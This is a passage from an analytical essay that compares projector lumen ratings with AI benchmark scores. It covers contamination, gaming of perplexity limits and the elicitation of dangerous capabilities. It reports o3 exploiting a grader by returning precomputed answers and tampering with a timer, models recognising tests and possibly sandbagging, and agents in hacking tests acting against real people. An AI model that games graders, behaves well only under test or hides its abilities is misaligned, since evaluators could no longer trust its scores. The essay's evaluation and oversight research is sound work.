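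The white readings are accurate, and someone who projects spreadsheets will benefit from the extra light. Kelley and colleagues accept this and treat text and pictures as separate uses. The ANSI figure misleads only buyers who take it as a guide to photographs or films.

### Colour light output

Their remedy keeps most of the old procedure and changes the picture. The tester displays three patterns, each made of nine tiles that fill the screen. Every tile is red in one pattern, green in another and blue in the third. The tester measures all nine tiles each time, which makes 27 readings, as Konica Minolta's *Measuring White and Color Brightness of Projectors* describes. Adding the three readings at each position gives the figure now called colour light output:

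colour light output = Σ(E_red + E_green + E_blue) ÷ 9 × A

The sum covers the nine positions, and A is again the area of the picture. No tile is ever white, so a clear segment adds nothing to the sum. Kelley and colleagues did not want to rely on switching the extra white off in the projector's menu. One projector had a mode named after sRGB, a common colour standard, that still added white light, although the standard does not provide for it.

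Karl Lang, one of the NIST report's four authors, had designed the test for 3LCD, a group that promotes LCD projectors and hired him as a consultant in June 2007. SVC Online's *A New Way to Measure Color Brightness* reports that Epson and Sony, two of the group's largest manufacturers, planned to add the figure to their existing products. Texas Instruments, which makes the DLP chips, objected that the test was intentionally built around LCD designs by 3LCD and could not accurately measure projectors with more than three colours.

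3LCD had an interest in the result, but anyone with a light meter can check a threefold gap. The objection about extra colours is stronger, because some DLP wheels have a yellow segment that brightens yellow parts of the picture, and a test that displays only red, green and blue doesn't measure that. The objection doesn't apply to the clear segment, which can brighten a red only by washing it out.

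The new patterns would also have inflated a CRT projector's score. Each tube lights only a third of the screen at a time, so the beam current is a third of what a white screen needs. Under the rough model used earlier for the Sony VPH-G70Q, the projector's limiter would let each tile be three times as bright, so a projector rated at 320 lumens for full white would score about 960 for colour. Kelley and colleagues intended the test only for digital projectors, so this probably misled nobody. But a test that closes one loophole can open another when it is used on a different technology.

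### Questions the model has already seen

The details of the ANSI test can be public because knowing that it uses a white screen doesn't help a projector produce light. But a model that has seen the answer to a benchmark question no longer needs the ability the question was meant to test. Developers train models on text from the web, where people repost and discuss test questions, so this contamination can happen unintentionally.

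A score can be suspiciously high. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. A model that guessed on those questions could still score about 95%, because each question has four options and a quarter of the guesses would match the official answers. The newsletter is therefore slightly too strict in concluding that a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. A score above about 95% would suggest that the model had learned the mistakes in the answer key.

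The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required a particular way of writing the repair, or checked for features that the task description never mentioned. These 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, yet Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%. It failed 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

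A model could pass some of these by luck or by guessing what the project's maintainers would write. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, which probably explains part of the score. The last few points on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of skill at repairing software.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam tested for memorisation more directly in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave models the description of a fault without any of the code and asked which file contained it. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on software projects outside the benchmark. The 23-point gap is good evidence that models were familiar with the material, but some of that familiarity may come from elsewhere. The benchmark draws on popular projects such as Django, so a model may know the names of their files without having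 seen the test questions.

Another approach is to rewrite the questions. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues wrote two new versions of 279 of the hardest problems in a well-known mathematics benchmark. One version could still be solved by the original method, while the other contained a small change that made that method fail. On the second version, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower than on the original problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Some of the drop occurred because the altered problems are harder, but the models also kept applying the familiar method where it no longer worked.

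Those two models are old, and newer ones may well cope better. The concern remains, though, because contamination is one possible reason Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell so far when METR left out the public tasks. Another is that those tasks suit the model, but a buyer would still be wise to rely more on the lower figure.

### Training for the format and fooling the grader

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train for the test, by producing thousands of new problems in the same style. This practice is the closest counterpart to the white segment. The gain on the benchmark is real and anyone can reproduce it, but it may not extend to work that looks different. The gain can also be large. Singh and colleagues doubled a model's win rate on a related test by training it on Chatbot Arena data.

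It is hard to say when such training becomes unfair. Training a model for a benchmark of realistic software repairs also makes it more useful to programmers, while practice at eliminating wrong options on a multiple-choice benchmark helps almost nobody. A tester can check whether training has improved the ability or only the score by giving the model a different test of the same ability. D's white output would have looked much less impressive beside a colour reading, and a coding score should likewise be reported beside the result of a second test.

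Models can also raise a score by exploiting the program that grades them. METR reported in June 2025 that o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of general software tasks. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the grading program in the research tasks. In one of these, where it had to make a piece of software run faster, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer so that its solution looked fast.

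A buyer can learn nothing about speed from a score obtained this way, even though the run passed the test as the tester had programmed it. Hiding the grading program removes much of the opportunity for this, and reading the records of successful runs catches some of the remaining cases. Neither helps if the test rewards the wrong thing, as the white screen did.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in response to signs that it is being tested. An artificial file name or an unusually convenient temptation may be enough. This problem is separate from contamination because it can occur even when the model has never seen the questions.

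The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This figure does not measure how often the suspicion made the model behave better. A model that suspects a test all the time, including during ordinary work, cannot save its good behaviour for tests. The 96% would be much easier to interpret beside the same figure for real customers' tasks.

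Even so, the suspicion weakens good results. Anthropic recently published scores for misaligned behaviour in four related models, where a lower score is better. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored best at 2.67. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Fable 5.2 may be better behaved in general, or it may just be better at noticing tests and behaving well during them. We can't tell which from the four scores.

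In a more familiar case, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution only then. Engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could find it. Training can lead a language model to behave differently under test without anyone planning it, and there is no single piece of code to look for.

The problem also affects tests of ability, but there it can lower the score rather than inflate it. Noticing a test doesn't help a model solve a hard problem, but a model could hold back if it had some reason to appear weaker. This matters most when a regulator or developer uses the score to decide whether the model is safe to release. New questions don't prevent either effect, because a new test still looks like a test. The tester has to make the whole situation realistic, or study the model's behaviour in actual use.

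### Perplexity as a common measure

AI companies are now arguing about whether to adopt one standard measure of progress, and much of the argument is about how developers would game it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester runs the model through a text that it hasn't seen and records the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next:

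log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural log of the probability a model gives each correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Log-perplexity is also called the loss, and developers measure it after pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns by predicting text.

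OpenAI also published its own scores, which it measured on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while the latest models score below 0.8. These scores are log-perplexities, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) makes clear. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as perplexities, but perplexity can't be lower than 1. Cotra and colleagues estimate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster.

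Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

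Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark. It saturates more slowly, it covers many abilities at once, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. Contamination is also less of a concern, because a model that had seen the test text would predict it better and get a lower loss, which would bring its developer closer to the limit.

A projector maker wants a high lumen figure, but a developer under a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse than it is. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised the publication of the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

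Developers could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, a developer might change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, train partly towards some other goal, or leave a mismatch in format between the test text and the training data. The finished product could be just as good, and customers wouldn't notice because they don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted a poor score on a composite index of abilities would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

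*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. In a less obvious version, if one token in a hundred belonged to some avoided group and the model gave each a probability of one in ten billion, the loss would rise by about 0.23. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, so this change alone would make it look no better than GPT-3.5.

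An auditor who read the training code and data would probably notice this. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out any hidden ability. They are less sure about changes that have an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p is 200 for both. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. Each company also currently uses its own test texts, so a shared set would be needed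 too. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

Kaplan also objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure any of the ability gained through reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Developers now get much of a model's ability from this stage, so the problem would remain even if nobody gamed the measure. The table combines OpenAI's losses with ability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

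| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that ability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over directly, partly because developers under a limit would put more effort into the later stages of training.

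Kaplan's remaining objection is that this extra effort could be dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a fault in the reward for even one can teach a model to chase the score, much as o3 did in METR's tests. A limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more of this training. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes partly from the four misalignment scores, which are hard to interpret because of Fable 5.2's awareness of tests.

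Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and developers to amend the standard over time. That seems right for a temporary limit, but the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are a strong reason not to use perplexity alone. Kaplan proposes adding an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all of these at once, but a model that can recognise the test could still deliberately score low on the ability index.

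### Hidden and replaced questions

The most direct defence against contamination is to keep the questions secret, as ARC Prize does with some of its games and Amazon does with its own coding tests. But to test a closed model, the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle store them. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from training for the format, because they can learn the style from a few published examples.

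When a benchmark is secret, outsiders can't repeat the test or find its mistakes. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions were public, and people could find the errors in MMLU for the same reason. If a secret benchmark had faults in 30% of its tasks, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, its scores might mislead buyers for years before anyone noticed.

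Testers can instead replace the questions regularly, using only material that appeared after a model's training data ends. They can publish each set once they retire it, so that outsiders can look for faults. But this makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. On the 198-question test used earlier to illustrate Miller's formula, the gap between two models has a standard error of 3.6 points if they take the same questions and their results correlate at 0.5. If they take different sets, the standard error rises to 5.1 points, which doesn't account for any difference in difficulty between the sets.

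The tester can rerun the older model on the new questions if the developer still offers that model. Keeping some old questions in the new set would also help the tester compare scores across the two sets, but the old questions are the most likely to have leaked.

A mixed design avoids some of these problems. The tester publishes a random half of the questions and keeps the rest secret. Outsiders can inspect the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the secret half has probably seen it. This check needs a large test. If a model scores about 80% and each half has 200 questions, the gap between the halves has a standard error of 4 points, so only a gap of about 8 points would stand out. With 1,000 questions in each half, a gap of 3.5 points would be enough.

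*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an internet forum post, suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead of questions with known answers. FrontierMath already has a section of these. No one can leak an answer that doesn't exist, and it is hard to fool the grader when a computer can check the proof. But once a model solves a problem and someone publishes the solution, the next model may have been trained on it, so the problem can no longer be used to compare the two.

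## When the highest attainable score is the right one to report

An inflated coding score may lead a company to buy the wrong model, but when a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, a score that is too low is more dangerous. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore try to find out what a skilled and persistent user could get from the model. That user may try many times, write better prompts than the tester did or retrain a stolen copy, so an average score under ordinary conditions can badly understate the risk.

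*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently explained how to build bombs when asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release. A tester who asked only in plain English would probably have recorded a refusal.

### Fifty attempts at 5%

Suppose a model breaks into a particular computer system on 5% of its attempts. A score of 5% understates the danger, because an attacker can try many times. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the pass@k rule again, with k at 50. The rule suits an attacker better than an ordinary user, because an attacker can usually tell which attempt worked and may need only one success.

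A tester who makes fewer attempts than the attacker may miss the ability. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail. Even after 50 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 5.8%.

The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 5% is an average over 100 systems. If the model always breaks into five of them and never into the other 95, 50 attempts at each would still get it into only five. If it instead has a 10% chance against half of the systems and no chance against the rest, 50 attempts at each would get it into nearly all of that half. The single-attempt average is 5% in both cases, so a danger report should give the success rate for each target as well as the average.

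The calculation can also overstate the attacker's chances by ignoring defenders. If every failed attempt carries a 10% risk that someone notices and locks the attacker out, the chance of eventual success drops from 92% to about 34%. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. In biology, a failed attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, and the user may not know which step went wrong, so 50 attempts could be impractical.

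### The developer's incentive reverses

A high coding score helps a developer sell a model, but a high score for a dangerous capability such as hacking may oblige the developer to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or delay the release. A company that would gladly test ten versions of a model and publish the best coding result therefore has a reason to stop after one poor hacking result. It can also lower the score without falsifying anything, by using a plain scaffold, setting a tight token limit or counting refusals as failures. Each of these can pass for an ordinary test condition.

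In an example protocol for testing how well AI systems can act on their own, METR (2024) warned that developers might face intense pressure to build or game new tests once a model had crossed a danger threshold. Under the accompanying guidelines on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, researchers may exclude or repeat faulty runs but must not use this discretion to lower the total score (METR, 2024). A significant drop after such a clean-up counts as evidence of gaming. For a launch table, a reader would want the opposite rule, that researchers must not use this discretion to raise the score.

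Developers sometimes report high danger scores despite the incentive to test lightly. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system during expert-led tests, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI published the Critical rating and released the model with safeguards. A developer that trusts its safeguards loses less by reporting a high danger score, and publishing the rating also advertises the model's capability. The temptation to test lightly is probably strongest when a model is close to a threshold and the developer has no safeguards ready.

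### How testers look for the maximum

METR's guidelines start with extra training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. If the tester has several versions of the model, the guidelines call for the one that scores highest. In the earlier example, choosing the best of ten equally good versions overstated a launch score by about three points. The same error is on the safe side in a danger test, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

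Next, the tester fixes what they can of the model's failures on a set of practice tasks before the final test. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with ability and a small repair would remove it. Examples are a refusal, a crash or a prompt that cuts off the instructions. If spurious failures occur in the final test, the tester must repair them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Failures without an obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, still count as failures if the tester has made an honest effort to fix them on the practice tasks.

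How the tester handles spurious failures can change the score a good deal. Suppose 100 runs produce 20 successes, 60 real failures and 20 spurious ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 40%. If the tester repairs and reruns them, and they succeed as often as the other 80 runs did, the score is 25%. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* acknowledges that its method may overestimate a model if testers wrongly treat some failures as spurious. METR also described the guidelines as informed guesses, since it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

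AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds other techniques, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. AISI also varies the effort to match different attackers. A lone amateur may lack the skill or computing power to run a team of AI agents, so the highest attainable score depends on the attacker.

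Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards, since an attacker may find a way round them. On 1 December, AISI (2026) reported tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated network called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI notes that the results don't describe the versions available to the public.

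In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) compared versions of one model with different safeguards. Production versions refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. But an early version rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the separate programs that monitor conversations. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. A tester with access only to the production version would have seen every request refused and missed the weakness in the model's own refusals.

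Finally, the tester adds a margin for improvement after release, because users will keep finding better tools and prompts. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. In its 2024 protocol, METR proposed adjusting the measured score upward to allow for this. It also offered a "very conservative" bound, under which a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours by METR's current method, so the bound no longer applies to leading models.

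### The EU Code's duties

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns much of this into formal commitments. Signing is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can show compliance with the AI Act in another way, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign accept the duties in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Appendix 3.2 commits them to elicitation that is at least state of the art. At a minimum, each company's elicitation must match what relevant misuse actors could do, as well as the tools and scaffolds the company expects customers to use with the model. A company that tests a bare model but sells it inside a powerful coding product would fail the second requirement, even if no criminal ever used the model.

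Appendix 3.4 of the Code also calls for enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the result. It gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 working days after first getting access and about a week after receiving the updated launch candidate. That may have been enough, because the Code's period includes designing the tests and SecureBio had already used some of its tests on earlier models. But the schedule left little time to explore unexpected behaviour in the version closest to release.

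Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, and Measure 7.3 requires the developer to tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model. The developer must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model.

These duties leave room for judgement because "state-of-the-art" has no numerical threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2, looking for concrete evidence such as flexible token limits in hacking tests or results for five attempts instead of one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% for matching its elicitation to likely attackers. The framework named suitable techniques but did not specify the resources an attacker was assumed to have or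 how much computation the developer would spend on extra training.

### How much the effort changes the result

The best recent measurements concern the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated 80% time horizons on a set of hacking tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the horizon of the leading models from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Testing only at the lower limit, which might seem generous for a short task, would have missed most of what these models could do.

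AISI explains this by comparing the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and can use billions on a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for risk. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

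A tester could set a more suitable limit by following METR's protocol, which recommends a computing budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour. If the expert earned $100 an hour, the budget for the 20-hour attack would be at least $4,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost $25 and 30 million cost $300. The tester could therefore afford to raise the limit to more than ten times the level at which models began to succeed.

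The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger limit, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates their ability more than it does older models'. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, probably because an agent gets little feedback on medical advice, whereas it can check whether a program runs.

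Evidence about other kinds of elicitation is more mixed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. But METR later found that Claude Code and Codex had no advantage over its own scaffolds. A comment on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the gap between what models show and what they could do has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now draws out much more of their ability.

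The comment is compatible with AISI's results because it concerns elicitation with the same computing budget that developers use in training. Today's models probably need less prompt engineering than those of 2024, but they can use far larger computing budgets. A tester with limited time should therefore raise the token limit before spending weeks on the prompt.

### Why no one can show that they reached the maximum

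A successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, but a failed one proves much less, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have worked. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound. Even a score that has levelled off might rise again with a different technique.

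How reassuring is a clean result, then? *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how often the procedure would find the ability if it were there. Call that chance q₁, and let q₀ be the chance of a false alarm from a model that lacks the ability. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and the procedure never reports an ability the model lacks. If the procedure detects the ability in 30% of cases where it is present, failing to detect it lowers the probability to only 41%. If the detection rate is 95%, the probability falls to about 5%.

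To estimate q₁, the tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the ability. *The Elicitation Game* builds such models by training them to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the tester's methods can't bring out the hidden ability without the password, their failure to find an ability in a new model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. METR recommends the same kind of check. A model may also underperform on purpose when it infers that someone is testing it. A control that doesn't do this would make the procedure look more reliable than it is.

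Testers also differ in how much effort they make, and they can't always agree on what that effort should include. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) finds no clear standard way to elicit what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A tester may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or isn't using it fully. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and justify their assumptions, such as that elicitation was adequate. They concede that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, but a regulator could still see which ones a safety claim depends on.

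Safety sets a further limit. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes giving AI agents internet access during hacking tests, to match the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring runs live before resuming most of its work. These precautions were sensible, but a criminal won't take them, so a responsible tester may never quite reproduce the conditions of a real attack.

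### Two figures for risk

One answer to these difficulties is to publish two results for each dangerous ability, one under standard conditions for comparing models and one under best effort for judging risk. Each should be published with the effort used. AISI's work already includes an example, a horizon of two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The proposal resembles SPEC's base and peak results, except that the best-effort result should include conditions ordinary customers can't get, such as extra training or missing safeguards.

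The standard figure is useful for tracking progress, as long as testers occasionally raise the budget. A budget that suited last year's models will understate what this year's can do by a larger margin, so the improvement will look smaller than it is.

The best-effort figure is harder to use. Two models might each score 15% under standard conditions. If developer A then reaches 20% after a week of elicitation and developer B reaches 45% after three months, B's model looks more dangerous, but the gap may exist only because A stopped sooner. A regulator who acted on the higher figure alone would penalise B for being thorough and give other developers a reason to stop early.

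For this reason, the proposal works only if the regulator sets a minimum effort and requires a wider safety margin from anyone who puts in less effort than the most thorough testers. The Code's margin for under-elicitation could serve this purpose, but the Code doesn't specify its size. An outside tester could also apply the same best effort to both models, at least for the abilities that matter most. METR hoped in 2024 that a small team could run its protocol in about a month for a few million dollars. A leading developer can afford that for a major release, but perhaps not for every update.

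Two figures may still be too few when a developer relies on safeguards. The best-effort score without safeguards describes what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model. The public's risk depends on how often a determined user can get past the safeguards, and measuring that requires a separate test in which testers attack them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that ways of eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share, so developers have a good reason not to publish all their methods. They can publish the token budget, the number of attempts and the weeks of staff time, and give the prompts and training methods to the regulator in confidence.

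One objection is that readers will quote whichever figure suits them. A developer could cite the 14 hours to investors and the two hours to reassure the public, and a campaigner could do the reverse. This will certainly happen, just as Sony advertised the higher of its two ANSI ratings for the VPH-G70Q.

But publishing only one figure would not prevent misuse either. Readers who saw only the standard score would miss much of the danger, and readers who saw only the best-effort score might compare developers who had made very different efforts. When both are public, a journalist can at least catch someone quoting only one. Developers could make the figures harder to confuse by always writing the best-effort score as a lower bound with its token budget, for example "at least 14 hours with 50 million tokens per task".

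## What a published figure should state and who checks it

A token budget beside a score shows readers how much effort the tester made, but not how far a repeat of the test may fall below that score. ISO/IEC 21118 (ISO, 2020) sets such a limit for projectors. The stated light output is a production average, and every projector must have at least 80% of it when it ships. The same rule covers the contrast ratio.

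Suppose a manufacturer advertises 2,000 lumens and a buyer measures 1,500. Without a tolerance, the manufacturer can reply that projectors vary and this one happens to be dim. The tolerance requires every new projector to produce at least 1,600 lumens, so the manufacturer has broken the rule. The buyer should also allow for the light meter's error. With an uncertainty of 4.4%, the earlier estimate for a careful laboratory, only a reading below about 1,530 is clear evidence of a violation.

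With only the floor, a manufacturer could advertise 2,000 lumens and build every projector to give 1,650. The requirement on the production average rules this out, but a tester needs several projectors to check it. If projectors of one model vary with a standard deviation of 8%, the average of five has a standard error of about 3.6%. An average of 1,650 lumens would be 17.5% too low, far more than chance is likely to explain. A magazine or a competitor could test that many projectors, but a buyer with one can check only the floor.

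ISO also fixes the names and order of the items, and the sheet must state that it follows the standard. The previous edition, ISO (2012), also required manufacturers to print the tolerance on the sheet. The current edition dropped this requirement, so a buyer who reads "2,000 lumens" won't know that 1,600 is acceptable unless they know the standard.

### Lumens outside the standard

ISO standards are voluntary, and a seller who doesn't claim to follow this one can print a number under another name. Lang (2026), in *Lumen-Gate*, mentions "LED lumens", "lux" and "light source brightness" as vague terms that sellers use. Light source brightness presumably means the light before it passes through the filters and the lens. In the earlier colour-wheel example, that would be 3,000 lumens for a projector that puts 1,000 on the screen. Lux doesn't measure a projector's output, since the lux reading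 rises when the projector is moved closer to the screen.

Lang, a projector installer, blames online shops for making the problem worse. A $199 projector listed at 12,000 lumens will attract more clicks than one accurately listed at 700, and few buyers can measure the brightness of either. Product-testing sites such as RTINGS can publish their own readings, but these help only the people who look them up, and the seller doesn't have to change the listing.

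Epson, a large maker of LCD projectors, has forced changes by suing its competitors. It announced settlements with ACROJOY (Epson, 2022), XGIMI (Epson, 2023) and AWOL Vision (Epson, 2024). TWICE reported its settlement with Dangbei, AVNation reported the one with Yaber, and CE Pro's *Epson Settles Lawsuit with AAXA on Deceptive Brightness Claims* (2025) reported the one with AAXA. The figures for TMY come from a repost of Epson's announcement, *Epson Settles Projector Brightness Lawsuit* (2025).

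| Projector | Advertised lumens | Corrected lumens | Advertised ÷ corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGIMI Horizon Pro | 2,200 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| AWOL Vision LTV-3000 Pro | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| Dangbei Mars Pro | 3,200 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| AAXA P6U | 1,100 | 500 | 2.2 |
| ACROJOY projector | 9,500 | 250 | 38 |
| Yaber E1 | 18,000 | 140 | 129 |
| TMY V08 | 95,000 | 95 | 1,000 |

Even the least exaggerated of these claims fails the 80% test, since 1,500 lumens is 68% of 2,200. The first four ratios are smaller than those between the peak and ANSI ratings of CRT projectors, and a different way of measuring could explain them. A different way of measuring is very unlikely to explain the 95,000 lumens claimed for the TMY. A common standard helps honest sellers who measure differently, but it won't stop other sellers from inventing numbers unless somebody enforces the standard.

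The corrected figures come from settlements, so they are what the two sides agreed on, and Epson gains when a cheaper rival looks dimmer. Lang lists default judgments against two other brands, Dr. J Projectors and Comaogo. Courts issue these when a defendant doesn't answer, so nobody challenged the evidence. In their settlements, Yaber and AAXA also agreed to use ISO 21118 from then on, which made a voluntary standard binding on them.

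### The iRULU order

The most detailed public record is *Epson America, Inc. v. USA111, Inc* (2017), an order by the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina against the company that sold the iRULU BL20 projector. The company advertised the projector at 2,600 lumens, but a laboratory that Epson hired tested several and measured about 80 lumens from each.

iRULU had test reports too. Two Chinese laboratories had given the BL20 about 3,715 and 3,869 lumens. They may have measured the bare light source, though the order doesn't explain the figures. iRULU used the reports only to show that it had had reason to believe its claim, and offered no evidence that the claim was right. The court replied that a factual basis was not enough and that "actual truth is required".

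The court then ordered iRULU to correct its listings within 14 days. Each listing had to give either 80 lumens or the words "undetermined lumens". To advertise a higher figure, iRULU would have to propose an independent American laboratory and a test procedure, and the court would have to approve both.

An AI developer that leaves a bad score out of its launch table faces no such requirement. If developers agreed on a short list of core benchmarks, a table could show "not tested" or "not disclosed" for each one a developer left out. Readers would then see the gap, though it would not prove that the developer was hiding anything.

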